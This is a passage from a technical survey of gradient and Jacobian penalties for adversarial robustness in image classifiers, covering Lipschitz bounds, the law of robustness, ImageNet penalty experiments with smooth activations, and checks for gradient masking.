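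Building the classifier in the proof also requires knowing every member of every class. With only a training set, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, and Huster and colleagues expected their own version to do badly on new images.

### Robustness on training images and on test images

Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several existing methods, including TRADES, which penalises how much an attack changes the network's output. They attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, and searched the ball around each test image to estimate the local Lipschitz constant.

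| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Estimated Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0% | 0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| LLR | 91.4% | 26.6% | 22.1% | 94.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

Adversarial training comes close to what the theorem promises on the images it has seen, and then loses half of it on new ones. Adding dropout to TRADES narrowed this gap from 43 to 26 points and raised robust test accuracy to 52.3%. The gradient penalty already fails on the training images. Its estimated Lipschitz constant is nearly as low as that of adversarial training, but its robust accuracy is half as high, so its margins must often be too small. (LLR did much better in the experiments of Qin and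 colleagues, so this version was probably not well tuned.)

Prach and Lampert proved in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that the gap can be unavoidable. In their example, an input has d − 1 large components, each +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny component. An arbitrary function φ of the large components determines the label, and the sign of the tiny component always matches the label. A classifier that uses the tiny component is perfectly accurate and trivial to learn, but an attacker can erase that component. A robust classifier must learn φ from examples, and because φ is arbitrary, the examples give no information about the labels of combinations that do not appear among them.

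With 50,000 training examples, the theorem uses d = 23. The large components then have 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Any learning method can do no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%, even though a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists.

Real images are less extreme but have some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained ordinary networks on parts of the images:

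| Components kept, of 3,072 | Share of the variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Directions in which the images hardly vary thus contain much of the information that ordinary networks use, and a small perturbation can overwrite it. On images made from the first 16 components and all those after the 512th, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 35%.

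They also tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks still lack expressive power, as Huster and colleagues had found. A fully connected network with modern layers, trained for 3,000 epochs, reached almost perfect certified accuracy at a radius of 1 on the CIFAR-10 training set but did much worse on the test set. A single convolutional design reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, depending on the training loss. At this dataset size, the main obstacle is now generalisation, though a much larger training set might again need larger networks.

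### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a lower limit on the number of parameters that a smooth fit requires. Take n training examples with d input components and labels between −1 and 1, and a model with p parameters. They assume that:

- the parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and the function changes smoothly with them;
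- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over nearly all inputs;
- the labels contain noise, so that even the best prediction from x has an average squared error σ² > 0.

If the model's average squared error on the training set is below σ² by some amount e, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant L satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

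L ≥ (e/σ) · √(nd/p)

Isoperimetry requires that the output of any L-Lipschitz function differ from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Points distributed uniformly on the unit sphere satisfy this, as do Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d per component, which have a length of about 1.

The proof first considers one fixed function and random labels of ±1. To fit them, the function must be near +1 on about half of the inputs and near −1 on the others. But the function is almost constant, so it takes at least one of these values with probability only about exp(−d/L²). The probability that it fits all n examples is then about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). That chance is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which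 rearranges to the law.

As an example, take 50,000 inputs with 3,072 components, the size of CIFAR-10, scaled to a length of about 1 and with random labels of ±1. Leaving out the constants and logarithms, the law gives:

| Parameters p | Lower limit on L |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 10 million | 3.9 |
| 154 million | 1 |

Fitting n training labels smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension, compared with about n for fitting them at all. The limit is nearly tight. A sum of smooth bumps, one around each training input, fits any labels with a Lipschitz constant L of order 1 and uses n(d + 1) parameters. With a smaller number of parameters p, projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions first gives an L of order √(nd/p).

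Bubeck and Sellke estimated how many parameters a robust model needs for real images, though they call the estimate highly speculative. Such images probably vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. If the effective dimension of MNIST is between 15 and 150, a robust model would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet the estimate is 10 to 100 billion parameters, and the largest LipNeXt has 2 billion.

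The law applies only to models that fit noise, so it does not prove that a robust network must be large. It does not cover clean labels, and stopping training before the model fits the noise avoids the conclusion. Having enough parameters also does not make a network robust or ensure that it generalises.

Bubeck and Sellke's universal law of robustness concerns the largest gradient a function has at any input. They note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. The law therefore sets no lower limit on a Jacobian penalty, which is also an average.

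Later papers relaxed the original theorem's assumptions. The theorem used squared error, while *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (2024) covers classification losses, provided that every label has some minimum probability at every input. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any bounded inputs, but its limit is only √(n/p), which is below 1 for any network with more parameters than training examples. The paper also proves a limit of order n^(1/d) for every function that fits the data, however many parameters it has. This limit matters only when n is exponentially large in d, and for the CIFAR-10 numbers it is 1.004.

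The missing factor of d comes from isoperimetry. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that, for moderate L, isoperimetry gives a much smaller bound on the probability of fitting random labels than a general-purpose inequality does. But many natural distributions are not isoperimetric, such as those with independent Laplace components, which have heavier tails than Gaussians. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the full √(nd/p) for a class that includes the Laplace example, under an extra condition on the model's capacity.

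The limit on parameter size is necessary in general, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that two-layer ReLU networks obey the law up to a logarithmic factor, whatever their weights. If a function's slope never exceeds L in magnitude, the slope can change by at most 2L where a ReLU switches on. L therefore limits the effect of each hidden unit, however large its weights.

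### Networks with random weights

A lower bound on the Jacobian norm can prove that a network is vulnerable. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that most convolutional networks with independent Gaussian weights at the usual initialization scale are vulnerable to small perturbations. Earlier papers had proved this for random fully connected networks. A 2025 paper had proved that random convolutional networks are vulnerable, but with larger perturbations than necessary.

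A random linear classifier gives the intuition. If its weight vector w has d independent standard Gaussian entries, then |w · x| is typically about ‖x‖, while ‖w‖ is about √d. The distance from the input x to the decision boundary, |w · x|/‖w‖, is therefore typically about ‖x‖/√d.

For a convolutional network with a single output h(x), whose sign is the predicted class, the proof has three parts. Each holds with high probability for some constants a and C:

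1. The output is small: |h(x)| ≤ a.
2. The gradient is not small: ‖∇h(x)‖₂ ≥ C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Within this ball the gradient has length at least 2C/3. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The third part fills the gap in the first-order argument. Daniely and Mehalel also show that a single gradient step of constant length is enough to flip the sign, with probability at least 0.95. If most of the N input components are of order 1, the input's length is about √N, so the ratio of the perturbation's length to the input's is of order 1/√N.

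The second part depends on J, the Jacobian of the convolutional layers. If u is the vector of random weights in the output layer, then ∇h = Jᵀu. Since u is random, ∇h is long whenever ‖J‖F is large. To show that ‖J‖F is large, Daniely and Mehalel use the fact that ‖J‖F² equals the average of ‖Jr‖₂² over vectors r of random signs, and then show that no layer shrinks such a vector too much. Hoffman and colleagues use the same kind of identity to estimate their penalty.

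The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, sufficiently narrowing channels and a smooth activation, so it does not cover ReLU. More importantly, "most" in the title refers to networks with random weights. The result does not carry over to trained networks, because training can change both the output and the gradient. Certified networks with orthogonal layers also keep their gradients from vanishing, yet they are robust at inputs where their margin is large enough.

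The theorem describes networks at the start of training, when their gradients are large relative to their outputs. This vulnerability need not last, since PGD training removed the growth of gradients with input dimension in experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

### Classifiers with zero Jacobians

The smallest possible Jacobian is zero, and Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, examined what happens when training pushes a network towards it. Around an input x, a ReLU network computes Jx + b, where J and b stay constant until a unit switches. If J is zero, the logits are just b. Weight decay keeps the length of b below some limit B, so the margin cannot exceed √2B. Conversely, a margin of γ requires the gradient g of the gap between the two logits to satisfy

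‖g‖₂ ≥ (γ − √2B) / ‖x‖₂

For a margin of 5, B = 1 and an input of length 10, g must have a length of at least 0.36.

Walker and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST images, combining adversarial training, weight decay and a Jacobian penalty of varying strength. With weak penalties, the Jacobian norms grew during training. Only strong penalties drove them to zero, and accuracy then fell severely. Walker and colleagues suggest that the limit on b caused the drop in accuracy. However, a small margin still gives the right answer, and the earlier toy function has zero slope at x = 0 but still has a gap of 1. The penalty may instead have outweighed the classification loss.

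They also derived the non-zero Jacobian that minimises the loss under a fixed limit on ‖J‖F² + ‖b‖₂² at each training input. If the network can adjust its loss at each training input independently, every row of this J is a multiple of x, because the shortest vector g with a given value of g · x is parallel to x. Without the offset b, the first-order distance to the boundary is then |g · x| / ‖g‖₂ = ‖x‖₂, so the attacker would have to erase the whole image. The real boundary may be much closer, because J changes as soon as a unit switches.

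### Compressed networks

Making a network smaller can make it more sensitive to input perturbations. Engineers often compress networks by removing weak units or replacing weight matrices with low-rank ones, and some train networks so that they compress well. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* argues that such training concentrates a layer's amplification of its input in a few directions. A matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1. If only four equal nonzero singular values remain and the Frobenius norm is still 10, each is 5, so the layer stretches some perturbations five times as much.

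In one experiment, a penalty on the sum of the singular values made the hidden layer of an MNIST network closer to low-rank, while its Frobenius norm stayed fixed. The network kept its accuracy under heavier compression but became much less robust, and the attacks aligned with the dominant singular directions. The same pattern appeared in residual networks and vision transformers. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but compressibility still reduced it by the same relative amount.

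Compressibility also made the networks vulnerable to universal perturbations. Enlarging the weights alone reduced robustness to ordinary attacks but did not create this vulnerability. Walker and colleagues' best Jacobian also has a single sensitive direction, but that direction differs for each input, so one perturbation cannot exploit it on every input. Other researchers, however, have found that compression through moderate sparsity can improve robustness.

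### Changes that a norm does not measure

Every bound on the Jacobian limits the effect of a perturbation in proportion to the perturbation's norm. Yang and colleagues caution that ℓp perturbations are only a small part of the possible attacks. For example, small movements of an image can have a large norm. Suppose a white vertical stroke on a black background, 20 pixels tall and 3 wide, represents a 1. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels by their full range. The change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √40 ≈ 6.3, but the digit is still a 1. Rotating the stroke by 6 degrees moves its ends by about a pixel and also changes some pixels by nearly their full range.

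A larger certified radius cannot solve the problem of shifts and rotations. Huster and colleagues found that about 5% of MNIST images have an image of a different digit within an ℓ2 distance of 4.06. A classifier that gave a constant answer within 6.3 of every image would therefore get some of them wrong. Protection has to target shifts and rotations directly, as tangent propagation did for small ones.

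Too much smoothness can also make a network ignore changes that matter. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image with pixel values from 0 to 1 into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust on more than one class. Errors can start at much smaller distances. For example, adding a bar of six white pixels at the top of the stroke turns the 1 into a 7. This change has an ℓ2 length of only √6 ≈ 2.4, well under half that of the one-pixel shift. If a network reads the original stroke as a 1 with a certified radius of 2.5, it must also read the 7 as a 1. The certificate does not detect this error because, as Brau and colleagues point out, certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at the time of the prediction.

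## 2022–2026: gradient penalties with smooth activations

In 2020, gradient penalties looked like a faster but clearly weaker alternative to adversarial training. They had done about as well on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1.3/255 but not at 8/255, and Finlay and Oberman's penalty had hardly helped at 8/255 on ImageNet. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used a very simple penalty and a modern network to come within five percentage points of adversarial training under AutoAttack on ImageNet. They attribute much of the earlier penalties' weakness to ReLU.

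### An ℓ1 penalty on ImageNet

Their training loss is

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225. The division by σ converts units. The network receives pixel values divided by their standard deviation, about 0.225, so a change of 4/255 in a pixel is a change of 0.070 in what the network receives. With both weights equal to 1, this would be the first-order worst-case loss that Lyu and colleagues derived for an ℓ∞ attacker. The weights 0.8 and 1.2 make the penalty one and a half times as strong as that.

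The network was a Swin Transformer of the "base" size. Swin Transformers are image networks that compute attention within small windows and shift the windows from layer to layer. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from publicly available trained weights and trained for another 100 epochs on unperturbed images. For comparison, they ran adversarial training with three PGD steps at 4/255 from the same starting weights. AutoAttack gave these accuracies:

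| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Adversarial training with three attack steps takes eight passes through the network per batch, two for each attack step and two for the weight update. The gradient penalty takes five. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 63% of the 2.94 seconds it took with adversarial training. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds.

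The gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training was 0.4 points at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255. The gap at 1/255 might have been larger if the adversarial training had been aimed at that budget instead of 4/255. At larger budgets, under PGD with 100 steps, the gap kept widening but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

A stronger penalty, with weights 0.6 and 1.4, raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The best adversarially trained model in the paper, a larger Swin Transformer that was state of the art in 2024, had a robust accuracy of 59.56%.

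On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an 18-layer residual network had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with the penalty and 42.1% when trained adversarially. The penalised network was much more accurate on clean images (77.7% against 69.8%). However, the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline. The wider one of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.0% under AutoAttack and 87.1% on clean images.

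### ReLU and smooth activations

The penalty itself was hardly new, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for the cause of the better results in the network. Swin Transformers use GELU, the function zΦ(z), where Φ is the normal distribution function. It looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. To isolate its effect, they took a trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and replaced every ReLU with GELU or with SiLU, a similar function equal to z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The swap alone reduced accuracy to zero, so they retrained each version for three epochs, including the one that kept its ReLUs. Then they trained copies of all three for 50 epochs with each defence. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 4/255:

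| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean → robust | Adversarial training, clean → robust |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% → 6.82% | 59.46% → 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% → 30.00% | 59.34% → 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% → 30.58% | 60.58% → 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU gained one point for adversarial training and 23 points for the penalty.

Their explanation is brief: the gradient of a ReLU network is not itself differentiable, so nothing guarantees that gradient descent can reduce it. A single unit is enough to see the problem. Write the earlier toy function as

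s(x) = 1 − ReLU(20x + b), with b = −2

The bias b sets the position of the bend. The bend is at x = 0.1 and the decision boundary is at 0.15. Raising b to −1 moves the bend to 0.05 and the boundary to 0.10, which makes an attack on the training input x = 0 easier. But the slope at x = 0 is zero in both cases, and so is its derivative with respect to b. When b passes zero, the slope at x = 0 jumps to −20, and its derivative with respect to b is zero again. The penalty's gradient therefore gives no information about where to put the bend.

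Now replace the ReLU with GELU, which barely moves the boundary (from 0.15 to 0.157). The first and second derivatives of GELU are

Φ(z) + zΦ′(z) and (2 − z²)Φ′(z)

where Φ′ is the bell curve. At x = 0 the unit receives z = −2, where these equal −0.085 and −0.108. The slope of s at the training input is now 20 × 0.085 = 1.7, and it grows by about 2.2 per unit increase in b. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore lowers b. At b = −3 the slope at x = 0 is down to 0.24 and the boundary has moved out to 0.21. (GELU dips slightly below zero, so for some values of b the push goes the other way. With ReLU there is no push at all.)

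This only works over a short range. If the unit's input were −10, GELU's slope would also be practically zero, and the penalty would again not reflect the bend.

In a ReLU network, gradient descent can lower the penalty only by changing the weights along active paths or by making the predictions more confident, and the penalty jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Varga and colleagues, who used their penalties to improve accuracy, saw no harm from this. The problem may become serious only when the penalty is strong enough for robustness at 4/255, which would fit the fall in the ReLU network's clean accuracy to 17%.

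The ResNet experiment used the same penalty weights and training recipe for every activation. A weaker penalty might have suited the ReLU network better, so a ReLU network can probably do better than 6.82%. Even with smooth activations, performance crashed without an adaptive optimiser (one that adjusts the step size for each weight, such as Adam) or with an initial learning rate much above 10⁻⁵. This happened because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity is another reason why earlier work had disappointing results.

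### Checks for gradient masking

The earlier history of gradient defences makes a good AutoAttack score necessary but not quite sufficient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore went through the checklist of Carlini and colleagues with their main penalised network:

- Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, from 100 to 200, raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points.
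- An extended version of AutoAttack, with further loss functions and attacks, raised it by 0.08 points.
- PGD examples made for the adversarially trained network left 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54% for PGD on the penalised network itself. The direct attack was stronger, as it should be.
- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew.

JARN had failed the first kind of check badly, since its accuracy was still dropping quickly between 10 and 20 steps. The results here make severe masking unlikely. AutoAttack includes logit-based losses and a gradient-free attack, so shrinking the gradient of the cross-entropy loss alone would not defeat it. However, it is a fixed set of attacks, and none was specific to this defence.

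Gradient-penalty training and FGSM training are the same to first order, but FGSM training with random starts eventually collapsed in a 100-epoch run, while the penalised network never did. At epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under PGD with 100 steps. As in the experiments of Qin and colleagues, a network can do well against a one-step attack by curving its loss surface, but that does not reduce a penalty on the slope at the start of the step.

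### Gradients that follow the edges of an image

JARN was designed to make a network robust by giving it image-like gradients, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.26% on CIFAR-10. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had more success with a related idea. In their ordinary network, gradients tended to be larger in flat parts of the image, with a correlation of −0.45 between gradient size and edge strength (both on a logarithmic scale). In both robust networks, the correlation was about +0.56.

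They then trained a network to have this property without penalising the gradient's norm. For each image, they picked a class at random, favouring probable ones, and took the gradient of its logit. The training term rewarded a high cosine similarity between this gradient and a map of the image's edges. On ImageNet, the network reached 76.8% accuracy on clean images and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

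Success depended on which quantity was aligned. Aligning the gradient of the loss, which JARN shapes, made no progress in 27 epochs. Aligning the gradient's absolute value gave no robustness, because the network learned gradients that flip sign rapidly across the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues regard the successful version as evidence that image-like gradients directly cause robustness. The mechanism is less clear, because training on cosine similarity, which ignores length, could still shrink the gradients as a side effect.

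### Away from the clean images

At the clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin Transformers are almost indistinguishable. These averages over 3,200 validation images describe the loss as a function of the input:

| Training | Gradient length | Spectral norm of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial training | 0.31 | 0.75 |

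Although the penalty contains no curvature term, it reduced the curvature at the data by a factor of about a million. This is encouraging for penalties that act only at single points, because it means the network did not keep steep slopes right next to the data, at least with smooth activations.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the straight line from each of 1,000 images to an adversarial version made by five PGD steps. The gradient norm rose along the way in both the penalised and the adversarially trained network, but it rose faster in the penalised one, and so did the curvature relative to the gradient. The adversarially trained network had a slightly higher loss very close to the image and a lower loss further away, which explains why the gap in accuracy widens with the perturbation budget. One would expect this weakness, because the penalty measures the gradient only at the training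 images.

Moving the penalty from the original images to noisy copies (standard deviation 4/255) closed little of the gap, raising robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0% after ten more epochs. Random noise hardly moves an image in the direction an attacker would choose, so it is a poor way to find where the gradient grows. Applying the penalty at PGD examples for one epoch, starting from the adversarially trained network, gave 56.5%, slightly above adversarial training's 56.1%, but this version no longer saves time.

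### How far the linear approximation holds

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how far from an image the Jacobian predicts a network's response. They studied encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector of features. A classifier is typically an encoder followed by one linear layer.

For a perturbation of length η in the direction u, the Jacobian predicts that the features will move by ηJu. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared this with the actual movement Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x), where Φ is now the encoder, over many directions u. They used two measures:

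- the size ratio, which is the average squared length of the actual movement divided by that of the predicted one;
- the average cosine of the angle between the two.

The size ratio and the cosine both equal 1 for very small perturbations. The *departure scale* is the smallest η at which the size ratio leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.11 or the cosine falls below 0.9. It is measured in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per pixel, so an FGSM attack at 4/255 has a size of four grey levels.

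In seven trained encoders, tested on 1,000 ImageNet images with 2,048 random directions each, the median departure scale (the perturbation size at which the linear approximation's error reaches 10%) was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels. Rounding an image to 8 bits causes an error of about 0.29 grey levels. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, or 4 grey levels, is therefore 13 to 80 times the median departure scale.

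The approximation fails even sooner along the leading singular vector of J, the encoder's most sensitive direction. In four of the seven encoders, the median size at which the movement departed from the prediction was at or below the smallest tested, 0.0066 grey levels. At about one grey level, the squared movement was at most 3.2% of the prediction, so the features moved less than a fifth as far as the spectral norm implies. The Jacobian at the image therefore greatly overstates the effect of moderate perturbations in this direction, but it understates their effect in typical directions. Along random directions, the squared movement peaked at between 1.3 and 8 times the prediction, at sizes of 0.7 to 3.7 grey levels, and then fell below it.

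Smooth activations do not prevent this. The median was 0.15 grey levels for a ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, and 0.12 and 0.16 for two networks that use GELU. A GELU network can be mathematically smooth and still bend sharply within a fraction of a grey level. GELU seems to help in the penalty experiments because training can flatten the network, not because the network is flat to begin with.

Adversarial training lengthens the linear region only modestly. These are median departure scales in grey levels, along random directions:

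| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

With ℓ2 adversarial training, the scale for ResNet-50 stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 for every budget. But as the budget increased, the squared movement that the Jacobian predicts fell by a factor of about 1,700, while the peak of the size ratio rose from 2.6 to 658. Combining these medians, the largest squared response per unit of perturbation fell by a factor of only about seven, though this figure is rough because the peaks occur at different perturbation sizes. It still suggests that the Jacobian norm at the data can greatly exaggerate how much a defence has flattened a network at the scale of an attack.

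DeepFool, the main attack in Jakubovitz and Giryes's tests, relies on the same linear approximation. If the approximation were exact, DeepFool's first step would always change the label. On four ImageNet classifiers, the first step changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images. Later steps correct the error, and the final perturbation was typically within 0.6% of the length of the shortest label-changing perturbation in the same direction.

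Szymkowiak and colleagues did not measure any encoder trained with a gradient penalty, so the implications for penalties must be inferred. In an ordinary network, the Jacobian at a training image describes the function in only a tiny part of the region an attacker can reach. A penalty at the data can therefore work at 4/255 only if it also changes the function well outside the linear region. It could do so because the same weights determine the Jacobian everywhere, and the penalised Swin Transformer did become far less curved. It would be worth measuring how far that network's linear region extends.

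### Variants tested with weaker attacks

The other penalties introduced in these years have much less evidence supporting them. Of the methods in this section, only those of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues have AutoAttack results.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023; preprint 2022), in *Jacobian norm with selective input gradient regularization for interpretable adversarial defense*, combined two older penalties, the squared Frobenius norm of J and the squared loss gradient. They applied the second only at pixels that a saliency map marked as unimportant to the prediction, so it suppressed gradients in the background. They made the map by computing the gradient at a noisy copy of the image and passing it through a small network trained, as in JARN, to produce image-like output.

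The paper derives the Jacobian norm as an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, which would be a reason to increase the norm rather than reduce it. The useful result is the lower bound of Jakubovitz and Giryes, which has the norm in the denominator, so reducing the norm raises the bound.

The reported robustness is also hard to believe. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, one table lists 57.6% accuracy under PGD, while another lists 53.7% under PGD and 57.6% under FGSM, so the first figure may be an FGSM result in the wrong column. Even 53.7%, measured with a PGD attack of only seven steps, would put this small network above LLR's much wider one, which had 52.8% accuracy under AutoAttack.

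Liu and colleagues checked for gradient masking by increasing the attack's number of steps and its perturbation budget. Accuracy stopped falling at 40 steps, and also once the budget reached 0.5. They interpret both plateaus as evidence of genuine robustness. The first is reassuring, but the second is one of the standard signs of masking. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can make every image the same grey, which limits accuracy on ten equally common classes to 10%. The accuracy axis in their plot starts at 45%, so the plotted accuracies are all well above that limit. Either the network masks its gradients or the attack was faulty.

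*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) proposes penalising the two-to-infinity norm of the Jacobian, which is the largest Euclidean length of any row. The paper's Jacobian has one row per input component, so it is the transpose of J as defined here. The penalty therefore limits the effect of the most influential input component on all the logits together, rather than the sensitivity of the most sensitive logit.

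Finding the longest row of a large matrix A without computing all of it is the difficult part. The paper's algorithm, TwINEst, uses the fact that the squared row lengths are the diagonal entries of AAᵀ:

1. Draw a vector X of random signs, one for each row of A.
2. Compute AAᵀX and multiply each entry by the corresponding entry of X. On average, the result equals the squared row lengths.
3. Average over several draws and pick the row with the largest estimate.
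4. Compute the exact length of that row.

For example, a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (2, 2) has squared row lengths of 9 and 8. A single draw estimates these as either 15 and 14 or 3 and 2, depending on the signs. Both pairs of estimates are far off, but the first row has the larger estimate in each, so the algorithm correctly picks it as the longer row, and step 4 then gives its exact length, 3. With more rows, a single draw can pick the wrong one. The number of draws needed for a reliable answer grows as the inverse square of the gap between the two largest squared lengths. With a refined version of the algorithm, it grows only as the inverse of the gap.

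The training experiments used four draws and a wide residual network. Under two-step PGD at 2/255, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 11.7% with no penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius norm and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity norm. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 20.2%, 20.7% and 23.4%. The new norm did best on both datasets, but 14.5% accuracy after two small attack steps is still little robustness. The norm also does not suit the test. It limits the effect of any one input component, which protects best against ℓ1 attacks, where the total change across all components is limited, whereas the ℓ∞ attacks used here change every component at once.

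### Penalties on latent features

Some recent penalties address other kinds of failure. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) wanted to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, the background in bird photographs is a shortcut if all the waterbirds in the training set are on water.

SITAR trains an autoencoder and a classifier together. The autoencoder represents each image by latent variables that vary as independently as possible. For each batch of images, SITAR computes the absolute correlation vⱼ between each latent variable j and the label, and assumes that the most strongly correlated variables represent shortcuts. The classifier receives the latent vector with noise of standard deviation αvⱼ added to each variable j. It learns to predict the right label and to give nearly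 the same logits as without the noise.

By the same expansion that Bishop used, the second requirement adds approximately

α² Σⱼ vⱼ² ‖∂f/∂zⱼ‖₂²

to the loss, where f is the vector of logits and z the latent vector. This is a Jacobian penalty with a different strength for each direction. Like tangent propagation, it flattens the function only where the change should not matter, but it chooses the directions from the data.

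In a test on coloured MNIST digits, colour matched the label in every training image, but the colours were mostly reversed in the test images. Ordinary training gave 0% accuracy and SITAR gave 70.3%. Noise of equal strength in all latent directions did not help, so the gain depended on targeting particular directions. On tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data, SITAR raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 83.3%. If a genuine feature has the strongest correlation with the label, SITAR will penalise the network for using it. When colour carried no information, SITAR's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 74.4% for ordinary training.

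Pal and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, and the theory gives no reason to expect protection against them. The penalty limits the classifier's response to the latent variables, but the encoder in front of it can still amplify a small change in the pixels.

### Layer-wise penalties and text

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, returned to penalising each layer separately. With φ for the activation function, zᵢ for the input to unit i of a layer and Wᵢ for the corresponding row of weights, the penalty on that layer is

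Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖₂²

averaged over the layers. This is exactly the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian, as in the contractive autoencoder, so DREG is very close to the deep contractive network of 2014. It also has the same drawback of punishing networks whose layers are steep individually but not in combination.

The size of the comparison is new. Martnishn trained 960 small fully connected networks, covering four activations, six regularisers, eight datasets and five random seeds. Average accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.55% with dropout and 76.27% with no regulariser. DREG's gain over no regulariser is statistically significant, but its gain over dropout is not. DREG had the best result on four of the eight datasets with GELU, five with SiLU, two with ReLU and none with tanh. Tanh is smooth, like GELU and SiLU, so smoothness alone does not explain the differences. The tests included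 wrong training labels and Gaussian noise but no adversarial attacks.

Two of the eight datasets consist of text reviews to be classified into five ratings. DREG's accuracy was 0.15 points above the average of the other methods on one and 0.02 points below it on the other. Martnishn nevertheless suggests that the method could apply directly to frontier models, because transformers commonly use GELU. These experiments are very weak evidence for that, since the networks had only two or three hidden layers and no attention, and they classified fixed vectors of 768 numbers instead of processing words.

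Unlike image classifiers, language models take a sequence of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, and one cannot differentiate with respect to a token. A penalty therefore has to use the derivative with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network. But an attacker who can change only the text has to replace, add or remove whole tokens, and even one replacement changes an embedding by a large amount. A small derivative at the original embedding limits the effect of this change only if the derivative stays small along the whole path to the new embedding.
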